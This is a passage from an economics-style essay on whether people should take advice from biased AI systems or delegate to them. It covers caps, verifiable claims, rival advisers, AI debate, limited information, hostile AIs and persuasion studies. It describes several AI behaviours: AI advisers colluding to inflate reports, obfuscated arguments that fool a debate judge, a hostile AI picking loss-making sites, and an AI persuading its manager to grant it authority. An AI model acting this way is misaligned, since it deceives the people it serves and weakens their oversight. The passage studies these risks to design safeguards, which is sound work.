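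Giving such an intermediary control can leave the manager worse off than asking for advice directly. Suppose the finance tool prefers budgets $20,000 below the most profitable one, and the manager lets it decide how much freedom the advertising system has. The tool would cap the system's spending at $50,000, and the manager would lose 460, compared with 308 if she asked the advertising system for advice directly. Liang finds that for some combinations of biases, delegating through an intermediary is worse for the minister than communicating through one, which reverses Dessein's ranking of delegation above informative advice.

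The problem disappears if the intermediary's preferences lie between the manager's and the system's. If the finance tool were biased toward budgets $5,000 too high, the manager could forbid anything above $90,000, and the tool would let the system choose freely up to that amount. The result would be the same as if she had set the best cap herself. So an opposite bias can be useful in an intermediary that only passes on messages, but one that sets permissions should have preferences between the manager's and the system's.

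### Principals who rule out some of their own decisions

Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013), in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, leave the final decision with the principal but let her remove some of her own options beforehand. One of their examples is a university that, after a trial period, must either grant a lecturer tenure or end the job, and can't offer more pay without tenure or put off the decision. Another is companies that set up their business software so that managers can't make certain trades.

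Suppose the retailer's payment software accepts advertising budgets of only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. The system recommends one of these, and the manager can choose any of the five. If it recommends 50, she infers that θ is between 30 and 50. Her best guess is 40, which the software doesn't accept. Since 30 and 50 are equally far from 40, she has no reason to reject the recommendation. The system gains nothing by exaggerating either. When θ is 50, for example, the best budget for its objective is 60, which is equally far from 50 and 70.

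The manager's loss is about 113, compared with 300 under the best mediation and 100 under full autonomy. She usually has to set a budget about 10 higher than her best guess, but she gets much more information from the system in return. If the software accepted every budget, she would cut a budget of 50 to 40, the system would start to exaggerate, and her loss would rise back to 308.

This method also keeps working as the information gap widens. If the bias is fixed, the permitted budgets stay about 2b apart, and the loss approaches 4b²/3. Of this, b² comes from setting budgets too high and b²/3 from the remaining vagueness of the messages. On the $1 million launch, again in units of $10,000, the manager would lose about 1.3, compared with 33 under plain advice and 1 under autonomy. A principal who restricts her own options can therefore keep the final decision with only a modest loss, even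 when the AI knows far more than she does.

When the bias is above about 0.197L, she does better than under full autonomy. For the $120,000 decision with a bias of $40,000, she should keep just two options, about $43,000 and $77,000. With money measured in units of $10,000, her loss is then 9.2, which is almost as low as under the best cap and compares with 10.67 under the best mediation and 16 under full autonomy.

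Autonomy's small advantage at lower biases depends on penalising errors by their square. With the five permitted quarterly budgets, the manager's average error is $9,000, compared with $10,000 under autonomy, so she should prefer the restricted choice if she minds errors in proportion to their size. Kolotilin and colleagues prove more generally that limited authority beats full delegation for any bias below half the range, if the penalty doesn't rise too steeply as errors grow.

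The manager has to choose carefully which options to keep, because keeping more can make her worse off. An extra option lets the system convey more information, but it also gives her another way to depart from a recommendation. To remove that temptation, she may have to space the options so awkwardly that the system rarely recommends some of them.

She also still has to make a promise, though a different one from the promise autonomy requires. She can overrule the system whenever she likes, but she must not be able to restore the missing budgets after hearing its recommendation. If she can change the software's settings herself, the system should expect her to add 40 to the list as soon as it recommends 50. The arrangement is more credible if someone else controls the settings and is slow to change them.

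## Can checkable claims, rival advisers or limits on what the AI sees make advice sufficient?

The manager could keep the final decision and lose only slightly more than under autonomy by removing some of her own options. She can do better if she can check the system's claims, consult a rival system, or control what the system knows. In the worked model, any of these can make advice better than autonomy, however wide the information gap. In practice, a more capable AI's claims may be harder to check, its knowledge may be harder to control, and it may collude more easily with its rivals.

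### When silence gives the answer away

So far the manager couldn't check anything the system told her. Suppose now that the system can prove what the right budget is, perhaps by pointing to a few sales records. It can't fake a proof, but it can keep quiet. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that in this situation the informed party ends up revealing everything it knows. Both papers are about sellers who know the quality of their goods.

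In the quarterly budget example, the range is 100 and the bias is 10. If the manager responded to silence with 50, a system that knew θ was 45 would keep quiet, because it wants 55 and a proof would get it only 45. The same is true for any θ between 30 and 50. Silence would then mean that θ was 40 on average, so she should respond with 40. But then the system would keep quiet only when θ was between 20 and 40, so she should respond with 30. This repeats until she takes silence to mean that the right budget is zero, and the system gains nothing by hiding a proof. Economists call this *unraveling*. It reduces her loss to zero for any range, while autonomy still leaves her with a loss of 100.

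The argument fails if she can't tell whether the system has a proof it could show her. Suppose a proof exists for 90% of decisions, regardless of θ, and she doesn't know which. The system may then be silent because it has no proof. Her best response to silence is 32, and a system with a proof hides it whenever θ is between 12 and 32. If she disregards unproven claims, her loss is about 140, which is worse than under autonomy. If she knew which decisions had a proof, the system could never gain by hiding one, and her loss would be 83, all from the decisions with no proof.

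Even when she does know, advice is sufficient only if she can check nearly everything. Suppose she relies on the system's proofs where they exist and on plain advice elsewhere, and loses 308 each time she uses plain advice. On average, this beats autonomy if fewer than 32% of decisions lack a proof. For decisions with a range of $1 million, the limit is about 3%, and for a range of $10 million it is about 0.3%. The limit is roughly 3b/L, so the uncheckable share must shrink in proportion as the range grows. If it shrinks more slowly, she should keep the decisions with proofs and give the system autonomy over the rest.

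### Mathematics with and without machine-checked proofs

Mathematics comes closest to this ideal. When someone writes a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can check every step, so readers don't have to trust the author. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large collection of results from an unreleased model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

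Readers of the other results have to trust the model or check the argument themselves. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated one argument and a construction that two other papers used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Lean would reject a formal proof containing such an error. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious.

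If unraveling applied here, readers would assume that every result without a Lean proof was wrong. That would be too harsh, because translating a proof into Lean takes work and OpenAI says it will add more translations as it obtains them. Readers can't tell whether the company tried and failed to formalise a given proof or hasn't tried yet. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that an independent group of mathematicians has asked AI companies to supply formal proofs whenever possible. If the companies agreed, a missing formal proof would be more suspicious, but readers would still have to guess whether one had been possible.

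A Lean proof can also establish less than readers assume. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen examined OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, so the computer seems to have checked a valid proof, but not the one in the paper. Lean also can't establish that a result is new or important. The published results are a selection, too. The model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the ones the model failed to solve.

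It is hard to say whether the checkable share is rising or falling. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results from its Astra model, and Quartz reported that Lean had fully verified all ten. By October the share was 42%, but the number of checkable results had grown, from 10 to about 156 if each of the 372 families of related manuscripts has one main result. The comparison is loose because the August results were a small showcase. People also helped to formalise them, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and such help is difficult to provide for hundreds of results. If AI systems learn to formalise results themselves, the share could rise again.

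An AI can't prove that its figure for the retailer's budget is right, as it could prove a theorem in Lean, because the right figure depends on how customers would respond to advertising they haven't seen. It can show that its software passes a test or that its delivery route costs less than the current one, but it can't show in advance that a forecast is right. So if people use more capable systems mostly for decisions that depend on forecasts and judgement, the share of advice they can check will probably fall, even if mathematics becomes fully checkable.

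### Two biased advisers

A second adviser can sometimes take the place of a proof. Suppose the manager has two systems that both know θ and both want to overspend by 10. She asks them at the same time, prevents them from conferring, and sets the budget at the lower of their two figures. If θ is 60 and one system says 60, the other can't raise the budget by saying 70, and saying 50 would lower it to 50, further from the 70 it wants. Each system does best by telling the truth as long as it expects the other to do so, and the manager loses nothing.

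If the systems answer one after the other, this stops working. The first can say 70 and the second can back it up, since both want 70. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, study experts who speak in turn. They find that consulting both experts is never beneficial when their biases point in the same direction and always beneficial when their biases are opposed. Even with opposed biases, a single round of advice never reveals everything, but full revelation may become possible if the experts can rebut each other in a longer debate.

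Systems that answer simultaneously can still collude. They could agree to say 70 when θ is 60, and neither would then gain by lowering its figure. The manager would learn to discount their answers, and their advice would become vague again. Two copies of the same model might collude without communicating, since each could predict the other's answer.

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, shows that two experts can reveal everything they know, however large their biases, if the decision has more than one dimension and their biases point in different directions. Suppose the retailer needs one budget for online advertising and another for posters. One system wants to overspend by 10 online but shares the manager's aim for posters. The other wants to overspend by 10 on posters but shares her aim for online advertising. If she asks each system only about the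 budget on which it agrees with her, neither has a reason to lie, even if each wanted to overspend by 1,000 on the other budget.

The two systems could both gain by making a deal. If each adds 5 to the figure it reports and the manager doesn't suspect anything, both budgets end up 5 too high. Each system then misses its target by 5 on both budgets, for a loss of 50, instead of missing by 10 on one, for a loss of 100. The manager also loses 50. Battaglini's method also fails if both systems want to overspend in the same direction, for example because their developers trained both on total revenue. Both are then biased on the same questions, so she has no neutral system to ask about them.

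The size of the information gap doesn't matter in any of these examples, so using rival advisers could in theory keep working however capable AI becomes. But greater capability might make it easier for the advisers to coordinate, since weak systems may be unable to predict each other or hide an agreement from the manager.

### AI debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems as rivals. They argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which has made the better case. Only one can win, so they should have no reason to collude. The proposal assumes that defending a lie is harder than exposing one.

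Debate also extends the idea of checkable claims. A judge with limited time and a single adviser can settle questions whose answers have a short proof that she can check, a class that computer scientists call NP. With two ideal debaters, she can settle questions in PSPACE, a class that researchers believe is much larger. The debaters narrow their disagreement step by step until it depends on one small point that she can check herself, so they don't have to show her the whole argument. In a first experiment, the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random and 88.9% when debaters chose them.

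A dishonest debater can exploit the judge's limits with an *obfuscated argument*, which Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats as a central problem. Suppose a system gives a 500-step argument for a budget of 90, and one step is wrong. Its opponent may detect that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step. If the opponent picks a random step for the judge to check, it has a one in 500 chance of exposing the error.

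Theorists have made some progress on this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes work from 2023 on rules under which an honest debater needs only moderate computation and a dishonest one gains nothing from having exponentially more. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), one debater breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. An honest debater can then win with about as much computation as its opponent, even when it can't locate the faulty step. But this result needs a stability assumption, roughly that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion, which may not hold for arguments that depend on a long chain of fragile steps.

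Experiments so far are fairly encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% without help to 88%, and that of weaker AI models acting as judges from 48% to 76%. But debaters in such tests can help simply by quoting the story, so we learn less from them about a judge who can see all the evidence but can't follow it.

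*Debate Helps Weak Judges* tests debate in domains where the researchers can verify the answers. It compares debate with showing the judge only an answer, and with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for one answer. Debate helped the judges. The paper also warns that some earlier comparisons made consultancy look weaker than it is by requiring the consultant to defend answers it wouldn't have endorsed.

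*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is less favourable to AI judges. It finds that debate can lead people, but not weaker models, to the truth despite their prior beliefs. Judges who started out less confident gained more from debate. The two studies needn't contradict each other, because debate could improve a judge's ratings on average without overturning the judge's prior beliefs. If people do respond better than models, experiments with weak AI judges may underestimate how well debate would work for a human principal.

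Debate probably becomes less reliable as the debaters pull further ahead of the judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) varies the strength of both and measures the gap in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. It also models chains of supervision, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. At a total gap of 400 points, which in chess would mean the stronger player wins about 10 points in every 11 games, the estimated chance of success is 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the three other forms of oversight studied. The chance falls further for stronger systems. The paper also warns that advanced debaters might collaborate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true.

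The worked model shows how accurate the judge would have to be. Suppose one debater defends the right budget and the other defends a figure that is wrong by d. If the judge chooses the wrong one with probability q, her expected loss is qd², while the loss from autonomy is still 100. With the 88% accuracy of Khan's human judges, debate is better than autonomy only if d is below about 29, or $29,000. On the $1 million launch, a plausible but false figure might be wrong by $250,000, and she would then have to choose correctly about 99.8% of the time. Debate therefore remains better than autonomy on harder problems only if judges become more accurate as the loss from each mistake grows, but the estimates above suggest that wider gaps make them less accurate.

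### Keeping the AI partly ignorant

The manager can also improve the system's advice by limiting what it sees. Ivanov (2010), in *Informational Control and Organizational Design*, studies a principal who can limit how precise an expert's information is without learning that information herself. Ivanov shows that when the two sides' preferences are fairly close, this control makes advice better than delegation, reversing Dessein's ranking.

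Suppose the retailer's system can learn only which of five bands (0 to 20, 20 to 40, and so on up to 100) contains the right budget. Like the weaker system that had only four possible estimates, it has no reason to exaggerate, because the middles of the bands are 20 apart, twice its bias. The manager always learns the correct band and sets the budget in the middle of it. Her loss is 33, compared with 308 under plain advice and 100 under full autonomy.

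The bands need to be at least 2b wide. At exactly that width, her loss is (2b)²/12, or b²/3, whatever the range. The table gives losses in units of $10,000 for several ranges and biases, with bands of equal width.

| Range (L) | Bias (b) | Plain advice | Advice with limited information | Best cap | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 33 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 1 |
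| 12 | 2 | 7 | 1.33 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 12 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 12 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 8.9 | 16 |

For any bias up to a quarter of the range, the manager does better by limiting the system's information and asking for advice than by giving it autonomy, even with the best cap. This holds even for the $1 million launch, where autonomy beat plain advice by the most. With larger biases, she can't make the bands wide enough to keep the system honest and still learn anything from it. She could then combine limited information with limited permissions. For example, with a range of 12 and a bias of 4, the less informed system with a menu of two budgets described earlier reduced her loss to 4.

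In practice, she would have to make the system's data coarse enough without knowing θ herself. For example, she might give it sales totals by region rather than individual purchases. Reasoning cannot recover information the data don't contain, but a capable system might infer more from those totals than she realised was possible, or use relevant information from its training.

Suppose the system can narrow θ down to bands of 10 rather than 20. It now has a reason to exaggerate. If the manager realises this, the most it can credibly tell her is whether θ is below 10, between 10 and 40, or above 40, and her loss rises from 33 to 203. If she doesn't realise and keeps trusting its reports, her loss is about 113. If she gives the better-informed system autonomy instead, her loss is 108. So a fairly small increase in what the system can infer makes autonomy the better choice again.

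Limiting what the AI sees works only if the principal deliberately wastes most of the AI's ability. A company that has paid for a more capable system may be reluctant to do that, especially if the same system needs detailed data for its other work. An expert who chose to stay ignorant so that he would be believed, as in Deimen and Szalay's model, would solve part of the problem, but only if the principal could observe what he had studied.

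### What to show an AI that may be hostile

All of this assumes that the manager knows the system's goals. *Friend or Foe*, a working paper by two economists at MIT and Northwestern, considers a designer who doesn't know whether an AI's goal is to help her or to do as much harm as possible. Its examples concern medical treatments, but the same arithmetic applies to the retailer's new shops. Suppose 40 of 90 possible sites are good. A good site earns $1 million and a bad one loses $1 million. The manager knows how many sites are good but not which ones.

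She could give the system more data about the sites and ask it which ones are promising. The September 2025 version of *Friend or Foe* shows why checking the report against known totals doesn't protect her. Suppose the data split the sites into a group of 40, all good, and a group of 50, all bad. A hostile system could report that the first 40 are all bad and that 40 of the other 50 are good. The report matches the total she knows, so she can't detect the lie. She opens all 50 sites in the second group and loses $50 million, when an honest report would have let her earn $40 million.

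The June 2026 version lets her fix the number of sites in advance while the AI chooses which ones to open. If she allows 40, the most she can lose is $40 million, because a hostile AI can no longer influence how many sites she opens. The paper shows that asking the AI for a report instead never does better than such a quota and can do worse. Limited autonomy is safer than unrestricted advice here because she cannot verify the advice she acts on.

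A smaller quota reduces both the possible gain and the possible loss. If she allows 20 shops, the best outcome is a gain of $20 million and the worst is a loss of $20 million. The paper calls the best available trade-offs between these two outcomes the *risk-reward frontier*. When the system's data may be perfectly informative, the frontier is a straight line along which each additional dollar of possible gain adds a dollar of possible loss. If she gives more weight to the worst case than to the best, she should therefore not use the system at all.

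She can improve the trade-off by limiting what the data can reveal. Suppose she gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8. With unrestricted data and a quota of 40, the weighted result is a loss of $10 million. Now suppose she cuts the quota to 15 and chooses data that can show a site is certainly good, but can never show that its chance of being good is below a third. A helpful system can find 15 good sites and earn $15 million. A hostile one can at worst choose 15 sites of which 5 are good, and lose $5 million. The weighted result is a gain of $2.5 million, the best she can do with these weights.

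The restriction is one-sided because fewer than half of the sites are good, so without the system she wouldn't open any. Evidence that a site is excellent helps a friendly system find shops worth opening, while evidence that a site is terrible mostly helps a hostile system find shops that will lose money, since she would have avoided those sites anyway. If most sites were good and she would otherwise open them all, she should instead restrict evidence that a site is excellent. A cautious designer should rely on the AI first in groups where the chance of success is close to even, because she can limit the harm most effectively there.

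In the model, the AI already knows exactly how the data relate to the outcome, so better reasoning doesn't weaken these limits. The designer still has to know how much the data could reveal and be sure that the AI has no other source of information. A hostile AI that recognised the addresses from its training data might know which sites were terrible. It could then fill its quota of 15 with those sites and raise the loss from $5 million to $15 million.

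## Does persuasive ability remove the protection of an advisory role?

An adviser can't set the budget itself. If the manager suspects that the retailer's system is hostile or badly biased, she can ignore it and choose the middle of the range. Her loss is then L²/12, whatever the system's goals. But this protects her only if she does ignore it, and in recent experiments AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters did. If a badly biased system persuades her to follow it every time, she is no safer than if she had given it control of the account. If the bias is small, though, persuasion usually leaves her better off.

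### What the option to ignore is worth

In the earlier example of the $120,000 decision, one unit is worth $10,000, so L is 12. Under full autonomy, the manager loses 25 if the system's bias is 5 and 100 if it is 10, and the loss keeps growing without limit as the bias grows. If she keeps the decision and interprets the system's messages correctly, her average loss is never more than 12, because she could always ignore the messages and set 6, which loses 12 on average.

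The option to ignore the system is therefore worth b² − L²/12 when that is positive. It is worth 13 at a bias of 5 and nothing at a bias of 3, where the loss from even full autonomy is only 9.

A wider information gap reduces the value of this protection if the bias stays the same. With a bias of 5 and a range of $180,000, she loses 27 by ignoring the system, compared with 25 under autonomy.

### Taking the system at its word

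Suppose the system persuades her with probability q, in which case she sets exactly the budget it recommends. Otherwise she is as sceptical as the manager in the worked model. Suppose also that the system can tell whether she will follow its recommendation, so it recommends θ + b when she will.

With a bias of 5, a sceptical manager learns nothing and loses 12, while a persuaded one loses 25. On average,

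loss = 12(1 − q) + 25q = 12 + 13q.

If the system persuades her one time in five, she loses 14.6. If it always persuades her, she loses 25, the same as if she had given it full autonomy, even though she still signs off every budget.

With a bias of 1, the manager loses 4 if she is sceptical and 1 if she is persuaded. If she is persuaded with probability q, her average loss is 4 − 3q, so persuasion helps her. This is because the system's recommendation is only $10,000 too high, whereas it has to be vague when she is sceptical. Persuasion helps her more on harder problems, where she loses more by being sceptical.

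Persuasion starts to hurt her when the bias passes about 0.289L, which is also the point where autonomy becomes worse than deciding alone. It removes her protection only when the bias is large enough for that protection to matter.

### Credulous listeners

A system that advises many people may not be able to tell which of them take its advice literally. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) adds this uncertainty to the worked model. The listener either believes the message literally, with some probability, or is fully strategic, and the sender doesn't know which.

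The system now exaggerates beyond its own target. Suppose its bias b is 1, the share q of managers who believe it is one half, and the right budget θ is 6. Its target is then 7, but it reports 8. A credulous manager sets 8, one above the target, and a sceptical manager works out that the right budget is 6, one below it. Reporting a higher figure would not help the system on balance, because the credulous manager would overshoot the target by even more. In general, the system inflates its report by b/q. It cannot inflate by the full amount near the top of the range, so in this example it reports 12 whenever θ is above 9.6.

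The table applies their solution to the $120,000 decision with a bias of 1.

| Chance that she believes it | Loss if she believes it | Loss if she is sceptical | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 4 | 4 |
| 25% | 12.4 | 0.44 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 0.10 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 0.94 | – | 0.94 |

Sceptics benefit when other people are credulous, because the system has to give exact figures to influence those who believe it, and the sceptics can decode those figures. Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that educating people about biased advice can backfire, because a sender who faces fewer believers reveals less. They favour reducing the bias instead.

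Credulous managers lose the most when few managers are credulous. When 25% are, a manager who believes the system loses 12.4, slightly more than if she had ignored it, even though the system's bias is only $10,000. The threshold of 0.289L is therefore too high for a system that can't distinguish managers who believe it from those who don't.

Ottaviani and Squintani also state that a listener who is certain to be credulous does better than one who is certain to be sceptical. This claim rests on Dessein's comparison of delegation with advice, so it holds only when the bias is fairly small, which in the worked model means up to about a third of the range. At a bias of 5, above that limit, a fully credulous manager who knows that the budget can't exceed 12 loses 18.1, compared with 12 for a sceptic.

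Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, remove the upper limit on the true value, so the sender can always exaggerate further. Sceptical listeners then learn the true value, but a sender that cares only about the average response can still get exactly what it wants. Suppose the retailer's system advises a large number of branch managers, one in ten of whom is credulous, and it wants branches to overspend by $10,000 on average. It can inflate every figure by $100,000. The sceptical managers set the right budget and the credulous ones overspend by $100,000, so the average overspend is $10,000.

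Kartik and his co-authors had financial analysts in mind. They argue that a firm that profits from deceiving credulous investors may not voluntarily separate its research from its investment banking, which gives regulators a reason to require the separation.

### Persuading someone who can't be fooled

Economists also use "persuasion" for cases where the listener is not credulous. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study a sender who commits, before learning the facts, to a rule for what to tell the listener. The listener knows the rule and draws the correct conclusion from each message.

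Suppose the retailer is considering 100 sites for new shops. Forty are good and would earn $1 million each, and the other 60 would lose $1 million each. The system's objective is to open as many shops as possible. It commits to recommending all 40 good sites and 40 of the bad ones. A recommended site is then as likely to be good as bad, so the manager has no reason to refuse, and she opens 80 shops. She earns nothing overall, which is what she would have earned by ignoring the system and opening none. Persuasion of this kind can take away the whole benefit of the system's knowledge, but it can't leave her worse off than if she had decided alone.

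In the advertising example, persuasive ability even works in her favour. She sets each budget at her best guess given what she has heard, so whatever the system discloses, her budgets are right on average and miss its target by b on average. The system's expected loss is b² plus whatever uncertainty its messages leave her with. It can't reduce b², so it does best by committing to reveal θ exactly, which removes the uncertainty and makes her loss zero. Ordinary advice is vague because the system can't make this commitment.

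### Persuading her to hand over control

A system could also try to persuade the manager that it is trustworthy. If it succeeded, she would give it too much freedom, as she did after the mistaken report that retraining had worked. If its bias is 5 but she believes it is 1, she sets a cap of 11 instead of 7 and loses 16 instead of 11.1.

Persuading a manager to grant the system authority could do more lasting harm than giving her a bad recommendation. A manager who falls for one inflated budget can be more careful next quarter, whereas a grant of authority stays in place until somebody withdraws it. A fully strategic manager would disregard anything the system said about its own bias. But a system might earn her trust by first giving good advice on small decisions, and she couldn't easily distinguish that from real alignment.

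### How persuasive AI systems are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners. In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to an AI or a person.

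The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved listeners 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved listeners 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The AI systems also moved listeners 5.9 points further than 19 professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, listeners could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7p, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21p.

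The AI systems' lead seems to come mostly from how much they write. They answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims, whether or not the claims were true. Whether listeners thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

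Among the people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is somewhat reassuring about elections, but less so about a budget that the manager sets soon after getting the AI's advice.

In an earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether persuasiveness grows with capability, using 19 models and 76,977 people. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. But two versions of GPT-4o, which were probably the same size and differed only in their later training, were 3.5 points apart. Among models whose developers had each used their own training methods, size had no reliable effect. If these results still hold, q depends more on how developers train and instruct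 a system than on how much it knows, and wouldn't automatically rise as the information gap widens.

The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to persuade with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making models more persuasive, since telling a model to make things up didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

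### From opinions to decisions

A manager can agree with a recommendation and still not act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people could sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the models and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Of eight persuasion strategies, using facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting people to sign.

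The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. By analogy, a persuasive adviser may most influence a manager who is already inclined to agree with it. Measurements of opinion, including most of those above, are therefore a poor way to estimate q.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring it. They paid people for correct answers to a quiz of ten two-choice questions. A persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer on some randomly chosen questions and for the wrong answer on the rest. The quiz takers knew that the persuader might not be helpful.

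People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. They got 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders, who also earned money for succeeding, reduced accuracy only to 62.4%. If people had adopted Claude's answer with probability q and otherwise answered as they would have alone, q would be about 22% when Claude was wrong and 41% when it was right. So people weren't following Claude blindly, and a single value of q is too crude to describe their behaviour.

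People were free to ignore the AI, yet on average they gained nothing from its advice and may have lost a little. Averaged over right and wrong advice, their accuracy with Claude was about 69%, close to what they managed alone. In a second study with DeepSeek v3, the average was about 71%, compared with 75% alone. A listener who weighed the advice correctly would have done at least as well with it as without it.

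In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied a choice with no right answer. About 2,000 regular e-book readers each picked a book to receive from a large catalogue, a fifth of which the researchers had secretly marked as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of readers chose one. With an AI assistant that listed sponsored books first, 26.8% did, and when the assistant actively promoted them, 61.2% did. The assistant largely determined what readers chose, even though they had full control of the decision.

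Whether this steering harmed readers is less clear. They could exchange their book for a dollar, and those the assistant had steered were about as likely as the others to keep it. Perhaps many books suited them equally well, in which case the bias was small compared with what they cared about. When the researchers revealed the promotion, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points.

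In all of these experiments people could refuse, and none of the AI systems asked for control over later decisions. Hackenburg, Wagner and their co-authors mention the danger that a misaligned system might sway its auditors, but they tested effects on policy opinions and small donations to charity.

### Can the manager protect herself?

Warning the manager about the assistant's incentive may not protect her. Salvi and colleagues told one group of readers in advance that the assistant would promote some books, and labelled each of those books "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without the warning and labels, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. These readers knew the assistant's incentive exactly, as the manager does in the worked model, and most of them didn't correct for it.

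Experience seems to help more. In the quiz, some people stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. They went along with Claude 72.6% of the time before such an episode and 60.5% afterwards. The equivalent experience with a human persuader made no difference. The analysis was exploratory, and people can learn this way only if they already know some of the answers, so a manager who knows much less than the system will seldom notice when it argues for a wrong one.

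An expert principal should be harder to mislead, but the evidence on this is thin. In the 2026 debating experiments, AI systems outperformed human persuaders by 5.4 points among listeners who knew a lot about the issue and by 7.0 points among those who knew little. These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't measure how far experts resist persuasion altogether. The listeners were members of the public, not professionals making decisions in their own field with an adviser whose incentives they had studied.

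A second opinion might help too. Suppose the manager follows the system only if it also persuades a colleague, and it persuades each of them independently one time in five. Her loss then falls from 14.6 to about 12.5 with a bias of 5, but rises from 3.4 to about 3.9 with a bias of 1, because she ignores good recommendations more often. An argument that persuades her will probably persuade her colleague as well, so the real effect in either direction would be smaller. These experiments all matched one persuader with one listener, so they don't test this. A rival AI that attacks the recommendation is a stronger form of second opinion, but it has the weaknesses of debate.

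She could also change how the system communicates. Holding AI systems to human length and speed cut their effect by 4.2 points, though they remained as persuasive as trained debaters. Or she could insist on exact figures. If the right budget is $45,000, a system that can't lie might say it is "at least $40,000", and a credulous manager might guess $70,000. Deversi reports a laboratory experiment in which such vagueness systematically misled some people. Requiring precision led senders to disclose less, but the experiment suggests that it improved communication overall and helped naive listeners most.

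In the worked model, a cap on the budget can protect her without relying on her judgement during the conversation. Suppose the payment software rejects any budget above 7, the best cap for a system with a bias of 5. She loses 11.1 if the system persuades her, as under capped delegation, and 12 if it doesn't and she sets 6. Her loss therefore never exceeds 12, however persuasive the system is. A system with a much larger upward bias could at worst get her to set 7 every time, for a loss of 13. As before, someone else should control the software's settings, since a system that can talk her into a budget could probably also talk her into changing them.

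## Do people choose between advice and delegation as the models say?

People follow the models only partly. In experiments, they give less freedom to agents whose interests differ more from their own, as the ally principle predicts. But advisers, both human and AI, reveal more than cheap-talk theory allows, which favours advice, though listeners often use what they hear poorly, which favours autonomy.

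### Human advisers reveal too much

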